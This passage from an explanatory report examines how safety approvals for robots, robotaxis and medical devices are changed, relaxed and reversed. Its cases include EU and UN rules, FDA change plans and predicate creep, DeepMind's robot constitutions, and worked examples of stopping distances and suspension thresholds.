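Cars already on the road complicate this system, because national law governs their registration. In 2021, Zastrow called for countries to harmonise those laws so that carmakers could send registered cars updates that affect their approval. Regulators had still not settled some details when they drafted a later version of the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R156* describes a proposal that carmakers no longer file a new declaration with the authority each time a software version changes, because they would already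 declare versions under each technical regulation. It also lists a proposal to track software for registered cars separately from software for new cars, which may have different hardware.

The carmaker's three checks depend heavily on what the original approval covered. Suppose a car stays where it is after a collision, and an update makes it pull over instead, as Cruise's cars did. If nobody tested the car's behaviour after a collision, the existing test results remain valid. An engineer would have to notice, without help from any document, that the new behaviour could affect safety. An update can remove a protection that nobody recorded, as the factory did when it removed one side of its fence.

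### When changing a machine makes somebody its manufacturer

The EU's new machinery regulation covers factory robots but not cars, or machines built for military or police use. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks in Europe.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". A change to a machine already on the market or in service counts as one only if it meets all of these conditions:

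- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
- It makes extra protection necessary, either guards or protective devices that require changes to the safety control system, or measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Whoever makes the change, whether physical or digital, takes on the legal duties of a manufacturer. They must reassess the machine and declare on their sole responsibility that it complies. People who modify their own machines for private use are exempt. A company that changes one machine in a production line does not have to retest machines the change doesn't affect.

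The table applies the definition to the robot cell with the open fence.

| Change | Substantial modification? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The owner replaces one side of the fence with a scanner | Probably | The scanner has to work with the arm's safety controls |
| The owner fits a heavier gripper, so the arm takes longer to stop | Perhaps not | Enlarging the scanner's existing field may be enough |
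| The manufacturer sends a speed increase that it planned before sale | No | The manufacturer planned it |
| A mechanic replaces a worn brake with an identical one | No | It is a repair that doesn't affect compliance |

The heavier gripper increases the risk, but this regulation may not require the owner to assess the machine again. The employer must still protect workers, but would have to discover the problem through a routine workplace check.

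The definition also depends on somebody recognising the hazard. An owner who doesn't realise that the arm can throw parts won't see a need for a guard against them, and may classify the change as minor. The change can then skip the review that might have found the gap in the specification.

The European Union expects manufacturers to cover, in their original risk assessment, any software updates they foresee at the time of sale, including intended changes in how autonomously the machine behaves. This works well for a specific plan, such as raising an arm's speed from 0.5 to 0.8 m/s once a better scanner is available, but a plan for "performance improvements" gives the assessor little to examine.

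For most machines, manufacturers do this assessment themselves. The regulation requires an outside body to do it for some categories, including machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and change their own behaviour over time.

### The EU's 2026 changes for robots with AI

Until July 2026, two sets of EU rules were due to apply to a robot whose camera system detects people. The machinery regulation covered the robot, and the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would have covered the camera system as "high-risk" AI. Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, a law in force since 27 July, most of the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply directly to machinery.

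The European Commission must now add requirements to the machinery regulation that reflect the AI Act's provisions on matters such as risk management, human oversight, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, more than 18 months after the machinery regulation itself starts to apply. Until then, the general safety requirements for machines apply, and manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act to help show that they comply.

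The European Union also postponed the AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products to the same date in August 2028, because the standards and national authorities were not ready. Under this new timetable, the old arrangement would not have applied AI rules to robots any earlier than the change does. Robots will wait longer for detailed AI requirements, mostly because of the postponement.

KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* says the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as moved rather than dropped. EUROGIP agrees that lawmakers intended to reorganise the duties, but warns that the result depends on what the Commission writes. EUROGIP's judgement is safer, because the new requirements do not exist yet and cannot be compared with the old protection. The European Parliament or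 the Council, which represents national governments, can still block the Commission's text.

A separate provision covers AI products that remain directly under the Act. If a company lawfully sells or puts into service one unit of a model before the deadline, it can keep supplying identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Any significant design change ends this exemption. This stops companies from using an old approval for a very different product, but it also gives them a reason to avoid or delay safety improvements that might count as significant.

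### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers obtain approval for some future changes when they obtain approval for the device. Manufacturers list these changes in a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and published the current version in August 2025.

According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a change control plan should describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application to sell the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) write in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance covers all three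 main routes to the US market, including the strictest.

Suppose a surgical robot has software that highlights blood vessels on the surgeon's screen. Its approved plan allows the company to retrain the software on images from more hospitals and release the new version to hospitals if it finds at least 95% of the vessels in a fixed set of test images. If the company also wants the software to steer an instrument away from vessels, the plan does not cover that change. Jha confirms in *Understanding the FDA's New PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* that changes outside an authorised plan still require FDA review.

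The wording of the test matters as much as the list of changes. A fixed minimum of 95% keeps the baseline from moving. But if the set of test images is also fixed, developers who retrain the software many times may end up fitting it to those images. Images the developers have not seen would give a fairer test.

Both the FDA and the EU's machinery regulation treat planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones. However, the FDA examines the plan before the manufacturer can use it, whereas most machine manufacturers in the EU assess their own plans.

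### How small differences led to a surgical robot

The FDA also clears many devices through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the *predicate*. The predicate may have reached the market the same way. Over several generations, the newest device can become very different from the first, a process known as *predicate creep*.

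*Left to Their Own Devices* traces a chain of three FDA clearances. In 1995, the FDA cleared a system that tested for illicit drugs. That system became the predicate for software cleared in 2005 to help diagnose autoimmune disorders, which became the predicate for a test cleared in 2008 to identify where a cancer started. All three used a computer program to compare a sample with a database, but a mistake by the cancer test could have very different consequences from a mistake by the drug test.

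Surgical robots have much longer chains. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* (Lefkovich and Rothenberg, 2023) traced the earlier devices behind the da Vinci Si, which the FDA cleared in 2009. The robot is not autonomous, since a surgeon controls its arms, but it shows how a complex machine can pass through this process.

The chain contained 50 different devices, the oldest from 1981. Because many devices appeared in several lines of descent, the full map contained 2,618 entries. The 50 devices belonged to 15 FDA product codes, which group devices by technology and use. The devices included tools that freeze tissue, electric cutting instruments, an operating-table accessory and a surgical sponge. Some branches joined when the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical, combined their functions in one robot.

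Comparing a device with each predicate separately can miss hazards that arise from combining their features. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a metal hip implant that combined features from three devices, each considered safe. The manufacturer sold the implant without clinical testing, then had to recall it because it shed particles.

Many links also have little evidence behind them. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite a 2022 study of robotic surgical systems by Liebeskind and colleagues, which found clinical data for only 19 clearances (7.3%). Manufacturers had submitted no supporting data for 73 clearances (27.9%). The researchers relied on public records, which may omit tests that the FDA saw.

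The FDA defends the process by arguing that manufacturers could hardly improve devices if every small change required a full application. Reviewers can also require laboratory tests where a new device differs from its predicate. In 2018, the agency acknowledged that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on predicates more than ten years old, but said this did not make the products unsafe. It had begun changing its reviews of surgical robots in 2014. It also stopped manufacturers from using one predicate for a device's purpose and another for its technology.

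That last reform would not have stopped most of the large steps in the da Vinci chain. According to Lefkovich and Rothenberg, these steps usually relied on several intermediate devices, each similar enough to the next. They suggest mapping all the chains and requiring extra evidence, such as a small clinical trial, wherever a device differs sharply from its nearest predecessor.

They did not show that predicate creep made the da Vinci dangerous. A new product code may also reflect an administrative decision rather than a change in technology. They note that the robot stayed on the market for more than 15 years without a major recall, though their list includes 98 less serious recalls for Intuitive's devices in the chain. Without the number of operations, we can learn little from those recalls about the risk to each patient.

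### Waymo's rules for releasing software

Robotaxi companies in the United States do not need federal approval for each new software version. The developer therefore makes the main decision about whether to release an update, and the quality of its own safety rules matters more than it would under a law like Regulation 156.

In a 2025 paper, Waymo safety researchers led by Francesca Favarò set out criteria for approving a software release. They base each decision on the residual risk the new software would pose on the road. The evidence includes tests of whether the car avoids collisions, predictions of how often it will crash, and checks on whether it follows traffic rules. Using several criteria helps because a car with a good average crash rate could still tend to drive past school buses.

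The people who can hold back a release under this process work for Waymo, and regulators normally act only after a problem appears. Outsiders can judge whether the published criteria are sensible but cannot check how strictly the company applied them to a particular release. Waymo's later recalls show that faults can still reach the road.

In safety-case templates written for Dstl, the British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer a more general way to review updates. The developer has to argue separately that a change is a good one, that engineers have implemented and installed it correctly, and that the company's system for making changes works, so a bad rule would not pass just because it was installed correctly.

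Reviewers also look for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim. These include gaps in testing as well as failed tests. Suppose a developer claims that new software gives way to pedestrians at least as reliably as the old version. A simulation in which the new version fails to give way is direct evidence against the claim. If no simulation fails but all of them used empty streets, the reviewer still has good reason to doubt the claim, because parked vans often hide pedestrians on real streets.

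### The lawsuit over Figure AI's safety plan

A company can also weaken the rules for its own staff without changing any software. On 21 November 2025, Robert Gruendel sued the humanoid robot company Figure AI, where he had been head of product safety, in federal court in California. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Gruendel claims he was fired days after raising safety concerns with executives.

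Gruendel alleges that Figure AI asked for a safety plan to show prospective investors, then weakened it after a major funding round (Particle.news, *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*). The round valued the company at $39 billion, about 15 times its value in early 2024 (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). The complaint also alleges that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch-deep gash into a steel refrigerator door.

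Figure AI denies the claims. It says it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and has promised to fight the case, according to The Rundown Robotics. No settlement or ruling on the allegations seems to have become public by early December 2026.

Many industrial arms that work behind safeguards could also fracture a skull, so the robots' strength alone doesn't show that the company was careless. The alleged change to the plan would matter more, because it could have removed such safeguards. If the allegation is true, investors judged the company by a plan that it no longer intended to follow. A company can generally revise an internal plan, and it may have good reasons to do so. But unless it has promised the plan to a regulator or customer, nobody outside the company has to review the revision or even learn about it.

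### Safety rules in ordinary language

Some developers now write part of a robot's safety rules in ordinary language. Their robots use AI models that can interpret camera images and spoken requests, so the models can also read a rule and judge whether an action would break it. Google DeepMind calls such a set of rules a "robot constitution".

The early version of DeepMind's robot rules, published with a system called AutoRT in January 2024, drew on science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. It also barred robots from attempting tasks involving people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. DeepMind also made the robots stop if the force on their joints became too high, and required a human supervisor to keep them in sight and have a switch to turn them off.

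Asimov's laws require a robot to protect people, obey orders unless that would harm somebody, and protect itself unless that conflicts with the other duties. In the 1942 story "Runaround", a casually worded order sends a robot toward danger. Its duties to obey and to protect itself balance out, so it runs in circles. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) uses the story to illustrate the tension between safety and getting work done.

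Instead of relying on people to foresee every situation, the researchers used AI to write rules from examples of danger:

1. A model starts with real images or hospital reports of injuries and generates undesirable situations that a robot could face.
2. A model turns these situations into rules, which form constitutions of different lengths.
3. An automatic amendment process looks for altered situations in which a rule gives the wrong answer, then rewrites the rule.
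4. The model that controls the robot receives the finished constitution and uses it to accept or reject actions.

The amendments tended to make the rules more general. For example, a rule to keep bleach away from a particular cup might become one to keep poisons away from anything people eat or drink from. The search for altered situations also produced difficult new test questions.

The researchers tested the constitutions on ASIMOV, a collection of questions about dangerous and acceptable behaviour in text and images, and measured how often a model's answers matched human judgements. The best result with a generated constitution was 84.3%, higher than with human-written constitutions or none. In September 2025, DeepMind released ASIMOV-2.0, which added video and covered more rare situations.

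Most of a robot's daily tasks do not raise the safety questions that the benchmark concentrates on, and some mistakes on the benchmark are refusals to do something harmless. A score of 84.3% therefore does not mean that a robot would behave dangerously in 16% of its daily tasks. A correct answer also does not guarantee a safe movement, since a robot may answer correctly that it should not hit a child and still fail to detect one behind a door.

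### An exception that permits a new harm

Suppose a kitchen robot's constitution contains the rule "Do not handle sharp objects." The robot refuses to slice bread or put away clean knives, so its owner finds it almost useless. The developer adds the exception "unless a person asks for help with preparing food," and the robot now slices bread.

A six-year-old who wants to cut an apple asks the robot for a knife, and the robot hands one over because the request fits the exception. The developer thought the old rule was meant to stop the robot from cutting somebody, but it also stopped the robot from giving knives to children. In the notation for specification gaps, this hazard belonged to *A*, the hazards that the old rule prevented, but not to *P*, the rule's recorded purpose.

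The developer could add a rule that the robot must not give knives to children. That would help, but the robot would then have to recognise a child from a voice in the next room. The rule would also still allow the robot to leave a knife on the table within a child's reach. An automatic amendment process might find some of these cases, but it can only correct the ones it generates.

An overall benchmark score could hide the problem. Suppose 500 questions describe harmless actions and 500 describe dangerous ones. The exception corrects 50 unnecessary refusals but makes the robot accept 20 more dangerous actions.

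| Result on 1,000 questions | Before the exception | After the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 130 | 80 |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 27 | 47 |
| Correct answers | 84.3% | 87.3% |

The score rises by three percentage points, although the robot accepts 74% more dangerous actions. A developer should therefore count mistakes that are a nuisance, such as refusing to slice bread, separately from those that could seriously injure somebody, such as handing a knife to a small child, and give more weight to the dangerous ones.

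The robot's behaviour can also change when its constitution stays the same. A new AI model may interpret "help with preparing food" more broadly than the old one did, so the developer would have to repeat the safety tests after replacing the model.

Such changes may not trigger a new assessment under the EU's machinery regulation if the manufacturer planned them from the start. The original risk assessment would then have to cover exceptions written later, as interpreted by a later model.

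## Limiting and reversing a relaxation

Withdrawing a permission is usually harder than withdrawing a bad software update, which a developer can do overnight if it has kept the old version. Suppose a city lets a company deliver parcels by robot. Two years later the company has bought 500 robots, shops depend on them, and the couriers who used to do the work have found other jobs. If the city now bans the robots, the company loses its investment, the shops lose their deliveries, and it may take months to hire and train new couriers.

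The burden of proof has also moved. The company had to show that its robots were safe enough before approval, but afterwards the city usually has to show that they are dangerous, often from records that the company holds.

### Three quick reversals

These obstacles do not always prevent a quick reversal. On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, which governs the city, voted 8 to 3 for an equipment policy that would have let police use robots to kill, but it changed its mind within a week. The robots were remote-controlled, so an officer would still have made the decision. The police chief called killing with a robot a "last resort option" in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022). *San Francisco rejects killer robots use amid criticism* (Zhu, 2022) gives the example of a mass shooter threatening lives.

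More than 100 people protested at City Hall the following Monday. The press release *Following Local and International Outcry, San Francisco Reverses Course* also reports questions about whether the vote had met state transparency requirements. On 6 December, the board banned lethal use "for now" and sent the issue back to a committee, so it could still allow such use in limited cases later. Associated Press' *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022) reports a unanimous vote, but SF Bay View's *SFPD’s killer robots are off the table for now* (2022) reports 8 to 3. Supervisor Gordon Mar, who had supported the policy, told California Globe (2022) of growing unease about the precedent for cities with weaker police accountability.

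No accident or test result prompted this reversal. It was also easy to make, because the policy had passed only its first vote and no service depended on it yet. SF Bay View argues that the ban will limit any later compromise, because supporters of lethal robots would now have to start from it.

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a construction closure on a motorway near San Francisco, and the next day another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. California's DMV withdrew a permission Waymo was already using, banning its driverless cars from every motorway in the state from 11 November, as Popa (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*. Waymo then paused motorway rides in its other markets. The ban will last until Waymo demonstrates that it has corrected the problem, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*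 (2026), so the burden of proof is back on the company.

Under the ban, Waymo still provides more than half a million trips a week on ordinary streets. Until April 2026, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). It therefore could not order Cruise to cut its fleet in 2023, and Cruise did so voluntarily shortly before its suspension. The DMV can now restrict a company's roads, hours or fleet size, or require a person in the car.

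On 31 March 2026, some 80 to 100 of Baidu's robotaxis in the Chinese city of Wuhan lost contact with the company's servers and stopped on main roads, where other vehicles ran into some of them (iFeng, 2026). Baidu suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day. China also froze new robotaxi permissions for several months, until July (San Vicente, 2026). The cars returned to Wuhan's outer districts in August, but by early September Baidu had not published the cause of the failure or what it had fixed (FintecDaily, 2026). Outsiders therefore could not check whether the problem had been resolved.

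Wuhan was Baidu's largest driverless operation in China, so a large investment does not rule out a quick stop. But all three reversals followed a visible protest or incident, and risk from several small relaxations may build up without such a warning.

### China tightens its rules on driver assistance

A relaxation is especially hard to reverse when customers own the machines. In a fatal crash in March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete roadside pole at 97 km/h, seconds after its driver took over from the driver-assistance system. On 16 April, China's industry ministry met nearly 60 representatives of the car industry.

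According to a transcript of that meeting described by Reuters in Insurance Journal (2025), the ministry told carmakers to stop advertising driver assistance as "smart driving" or "autonomous driving". It also required them to get approval before using remote updates to test and improve these systems in cars they had already delivered. In its own announcement, the ministry was less specific, telling carmakers to test their systems rigorously, define the systems' limits and avoid exaggeration, according to *Chinese Regulator Forbids Carmakers From Overhyping Smart Driving Features* (Xiao, 2025).

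The crash did not cause all of this. The ministry and the market regulator had issued new update rules on 25 February, before the crash. CMS's *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*, a law-firm summary, describes four kinds of update:

- An update that leaves the car's main technical parameters unchanged needs only a filing.
- One that changes those parameters needs a permit first.
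- One that concerns autonomous driving functions also needs a permit.
- One that repairs a defect must follow the recall rules, and the carmaker must stop making and selling the defective cars.

Carmakers must also report accidents within 48 hours, or 24 if someone is hurt or killed. Their quarterly reports, unlike NHTSA's general crash reports, include the distance driven with the system on. Officials wanted fewer updates because they had come to see updates as hasty fixes for defective products, according to Energy Connects' *China Reining In Smart Driving Tech Weeks After Fatal Crash*.

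A mandatory safety standard for driver assistance followed in June 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, 21 months after the crash. It covers data recording, user training, and track and road tests. Work on it began in 2024, before the crash, according to the ministry's announcement, republished by Sina (2026). By the time the standard appeared, 70% of new passenger cars had such systems, according to Xinhua's *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026). None of these measures removed driver assistance from cars that people already owned.

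In August 2026, the ministry announced a separate mandatory standard for automated driving, as China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports. According to iFeng, the June draft required cars to handle a loss of communications without remote help, something Baidu's cars had failed to do safely in Wuhan.

### Six tools compared

An authority can make a later reversal easier by attaching limits when it grants a permission.

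| Tool | Who must act? | On what evidence? | How does it fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry date | The company, by applying again | Its record since approval | Renewal becomes routine |
| Fleet cap | The company, by staying below it | The number of machines | Each machine works longer, or many companies each get their own cap |
| Staged permission | The company, by asking for the next stage | Results from the last stage | Each stage becomes the new baseline |
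| Preset condition for suspension | The authority, or software that stops the machine | A measurement that crosses a threshold | Nobody measures the right hazard, or reports arrive late |
| Recall | The company, or the regulator if it refuses | A defect | Somebody may already be hurt, and the repair may not work |
| Review of combined effects | An authority with the original assessment | Every change since then | Nobody has the duty to do it |

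An expiry date ends a permission even if nobody acts. Some rules weaken this safeguard, as Part 555 does by extending a car's exemption while NHTSA considers a renewal.

California now grants permission in stages. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test an ordinary car for 50,000 miles with a safety driver before testing without one, and for another 50,000 miles before starting commercial service. Driving 50,000 miles without a crash only supports an upper limit on the crash rate of about one per 17,000 miles. The mileage can reveal gross faults, but the company must also submit a safety case.

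A preset condition for limiting or reversing a relaxation should leave little room for dispute. NHTSA can stop Zoox's whole fleet if it identifies an imminent danger, but someone must first decide what counts as an imminent danger. A recall doesn't require anyone to predict the problem, but Waymo's June recall did not keep its cars out of construction zones in November.

### How fast should a fleet grow?

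*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) analyses a cap on how fast a company may expand a technology. People learn about the technology's dangers by using more of it and by waiting, since some side effects take time to appear. The cap rises as evidence accumulates, and the company may expand more slowly than the cap allows without penalty.

They prove that, in their model, this policy gives the public the best guaranteed outcome when the regulator does not know what the company knows. If the company grows more slowly than the cap allows, perhaps because it has seen a danger, the public does at least as well as if the regulator had directed the growth itself. They assume that expansion is irreversible and that the regulator can work out the best path from its own information.

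An example with invented numbers shows why irreversibility matters. A city can allow 1,000 robots at once, or 100 for a year and then the rest if they prove safe. Over five years, each robot brings one unit of benefit a year if the design is safe, and does three units of net harm a year if it is not. Any problem becomes obvious after a year.

| Policy | Expected benefit if the chance of an unsafe design is 20% | If the chance is 2% |
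|---|---|---|
| All at once, with no way to withdraw them | 1,000 | 4,600 |
| 100 first, with no way to withdraw them | 2,980 | 3,988 |
| All at once, withdrawn after a year if unsafe | 3,400 | 4,840 |

Starting small is much better when the design is doubtful, and worse when it is almost certainly safe. Being able to withdraw the robots helps in both cases, so a city that can reverse its decision can justify granting permission sooner. But if the design is unsafe, the last policy exposes the public to 1,000 of these robots for a year. Somebody who treats safety as a set of constraints could reject the policy for that reason, whatever its average outcome.

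### Reviews that agencies plan in advance

Researchers use the term *planned adaptive regulation* for rules that include a plan for their own review and revision. IRGC (2018), an international risk governance body, lists autonomous cars as one possible use. In *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) require both a commitment to re-examine the rule and a systematic effort to gather new evidence for that review.

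The researchers examined 32 US review schemes and found only five that met both conditions. In six others, agencies had promised reviews every two, three or five years, but the researchers could not confirm that any had taken place. NHTSA did study the effects of its past safety rules, but staff knew of no case in which it had used the results to adjust a rule. The search was informal, so five in 32 is only a rough guide to how common such schemes are.

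The best example was the US air quality programme. Congress requires a scientific review of each standard every five years, and outside scientists check the evidence before officials decide what to change. The agency often ran late and began some reviews only after opponents sued. Even so, it tightened some standards and relaxed others. It also changed its target from all airborne particles to the smallest ones after studies linked those most strongly to illness. Congress had paid for research timed to inform the reviews, so officials had new evidence to consider.

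Under *adaptive licensing* (Oye, 2016, *Lessons of the Past*), a drug regulator approves a new drug earlier but only for some patients, follows them closely, and then revises the licence. The equivalent for robots would be approving a small fleet and requiring detailed reporting.

*Experimental legislation* permits something for a limited time or group to find out whether a permanent rule would work. China's February 2025 notice includes a version called "sandbox supervision", in which carmakers submit test plans and risk assessments and the market regulator guides further testing. An experiment needs a comparison. If a city allows robots in every district at once, it cannot easily tell whether a rise in pavement injuries came from the robots or from a busy summer. Allowing them in half the districts first would let the city compare injuries in districts with and without robots.

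### Smith's licensing proposal

Bryant Walker Smith, a US law professor, proposes that developers define what reasonable risk means for their product and then demonstrate that they meet it. Smith (2014) sets out the process in *Developing Danger*:

1. The developer documents its design, its tests and its plans for monitoring the product in use.
2. It publishes these as a safety case.
3. The regulator, competitors and the public comment, and the developer responds publicly.
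4. The regulator decides whether the safety case is reasonable.
5. The developer certifies that its product follows the safety case, and may then sell it.

Smith considers licensing most justified where a failure could seriously and irreversibly harm people who don't use the product. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian could cause such harm.

The proposal could make reversal easier because the permission depends on the developer keeping to its own safety case. An authority could act on a broken commitment without first proving that the product is dangerous. But a developer has a reason to make vague commitments, and commenters can only object to what they notice. Smith also lists delay, excessive caution, stagnation and industry influence over the regulator among the challenges.

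Smith (2019) suggests that an automated vehicle already in use should be at least as safe as a human performing the same manoeuvre, at least as safe as a comparable automated vehicle, and safer than the last automated vehicle that failed. The third requirement makes the baseline stricter over time.

Smith (2026) argues in *Answers to the Democratic Questions for the Record* that the best available predictor of a system's safety is whether its developer deserves trust. Trustworthiness is hard to turn into a condition for suspension, but a regulator can check whether a company's reports are complete and true.

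### A delivery robot after three relaxations

Suppose a city lets a company run 50 delivery robots on its pavements. The rules limit them to 6 km/h, a loaded weight of 40 kg, and eight hours of work a day, in daylight. The city then relaxes one limit a year. The robots take half a second to react, and their brakes produce the same force whatever the load.

| Rules | Speed | Weight | Daily hours | Stopping distance | Distance at which the robot detects a child |
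|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 km/h | 40 kg | 8, in daylight | 1.5 m | 5 m |
| After year 1 | 9 km/h | 40 kg | 8, in daylight | 2.8 m | 5 m |
| After year 2 | 9 km/h | 60 kg | 8, in daylight | 3.6 m | 5 m |
| After year 3 | 9 km/h | 60 kg | 16, partly in darkness | 3.6 m | 3 m in darkness |

The first reviewer checks that the faster robot can still stop within 5 m. The second does the same for the heavier robot. The third finds that the city limited the hours to avoid noise at night. The robots are quiet and the pavements are emptier in the evening, so the third reviewer approves the change. But the old limit also kept the robots in daylight, which nobody had recorded as a safety measure.

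A robot now needs 3.6 m to stop, but in the dark it detects a child from only 3 m away. If the child stands still, the robot hits the child at about 4.5 km/h. Any one of the three changes, made alone to the original rules, would have left a margin of more than 1.4 m.

A review against the original baseline would list the conditions that made the first permission safe, including daylight and a stopping distance of 1.5 m, and check whether each still holds under all the new rules together. It would also show that each robot now works twice as many hours and carries 3.4 times as much energy at full speed. The city would not have to reverse every change. Limiting the robots to 6 km/h after dark would reduce the stopping distance to 1.9 m, even at the higher weight.

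The other tools would help less. If each relaxation had its own expiry date, three separate renewals could repeat the same mistake. A cap of 50 robots would limit the number of injuries, but the longer hours would double the fleet's working time without breaching the cap. A recall might fail because the robot works as its designers intended. A small evening trial could reveal the problem if the company measured detection distances, but a few weeks without a collision would not reveal it.

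A preset condition for suspension needs a carefully chosen threshold. Suppose the city accepts one contact with a pedestrian per 10,000 robot-hours. The fleet now works 24,000 hours a month, so a fleet exactly at that limit would average 2.4 contacts a month. Suspending it after the first contact would stop such a fleet in 91% of months. Suspending it only after the sixth would stop such a fleet in 4% of months, but would miss a tripling of the contact rate in 28% of months. The city would do better to suspend evening work whenever the stopping distance exceeded the detection distance, because it would not have to wait for anybody to be hit.

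### The cost of repeated review

The main objection to expiry dates and repeated reviews is that they discourage investment and delay machines that could save lives. Montgomery and McLaughlin report that nearly 9,100 people died in US crashes involving alcohol-impaired drivers in 2014, and think automated driving could prevent most such deaths. If a car would prevent 1% of these deaths each year, a review that delayed it by a year would lead to about 91 more deaths. That is a strong reason to review quickly, if the car is as safe as its supporters expect.

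Uncertainty about renewal can deter investment more than the expiry date itself. Suppose a robot takes two and a half years to pay for itself and would last for three. If the company must renew its permit every year and has an 80% chance each time, it can expect only 2.44 years of work from the robot, so it will not buy one. If the city publishes clear criteria and the company is 95% sure of meeting them each year, the expected working life rises to 2.85 years and the purchase makes sense.

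There is little evidence from real markets on the effects of stricter rules. Analysts and industry sources told Reuters in 2025 that China's stricter rules would raise costs and slow the development and adoption of driver assistance. Adoption remained high in 2026, when 70% of new cars had driver assistance, but that figure doesn't show how much higher adoption would have been under looser rules.

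In California, the number of companies with permits to test with a driver has fallen from a peak of 58 to 36. Mergers and business failures could explain some of the fall, which came before most of the 2026 rules could have had any effect. Smith reports that some companies prefer California for its certainty and others prefer Texas for its flexibility, while Waymo operates in both. By September 2025, Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in California.
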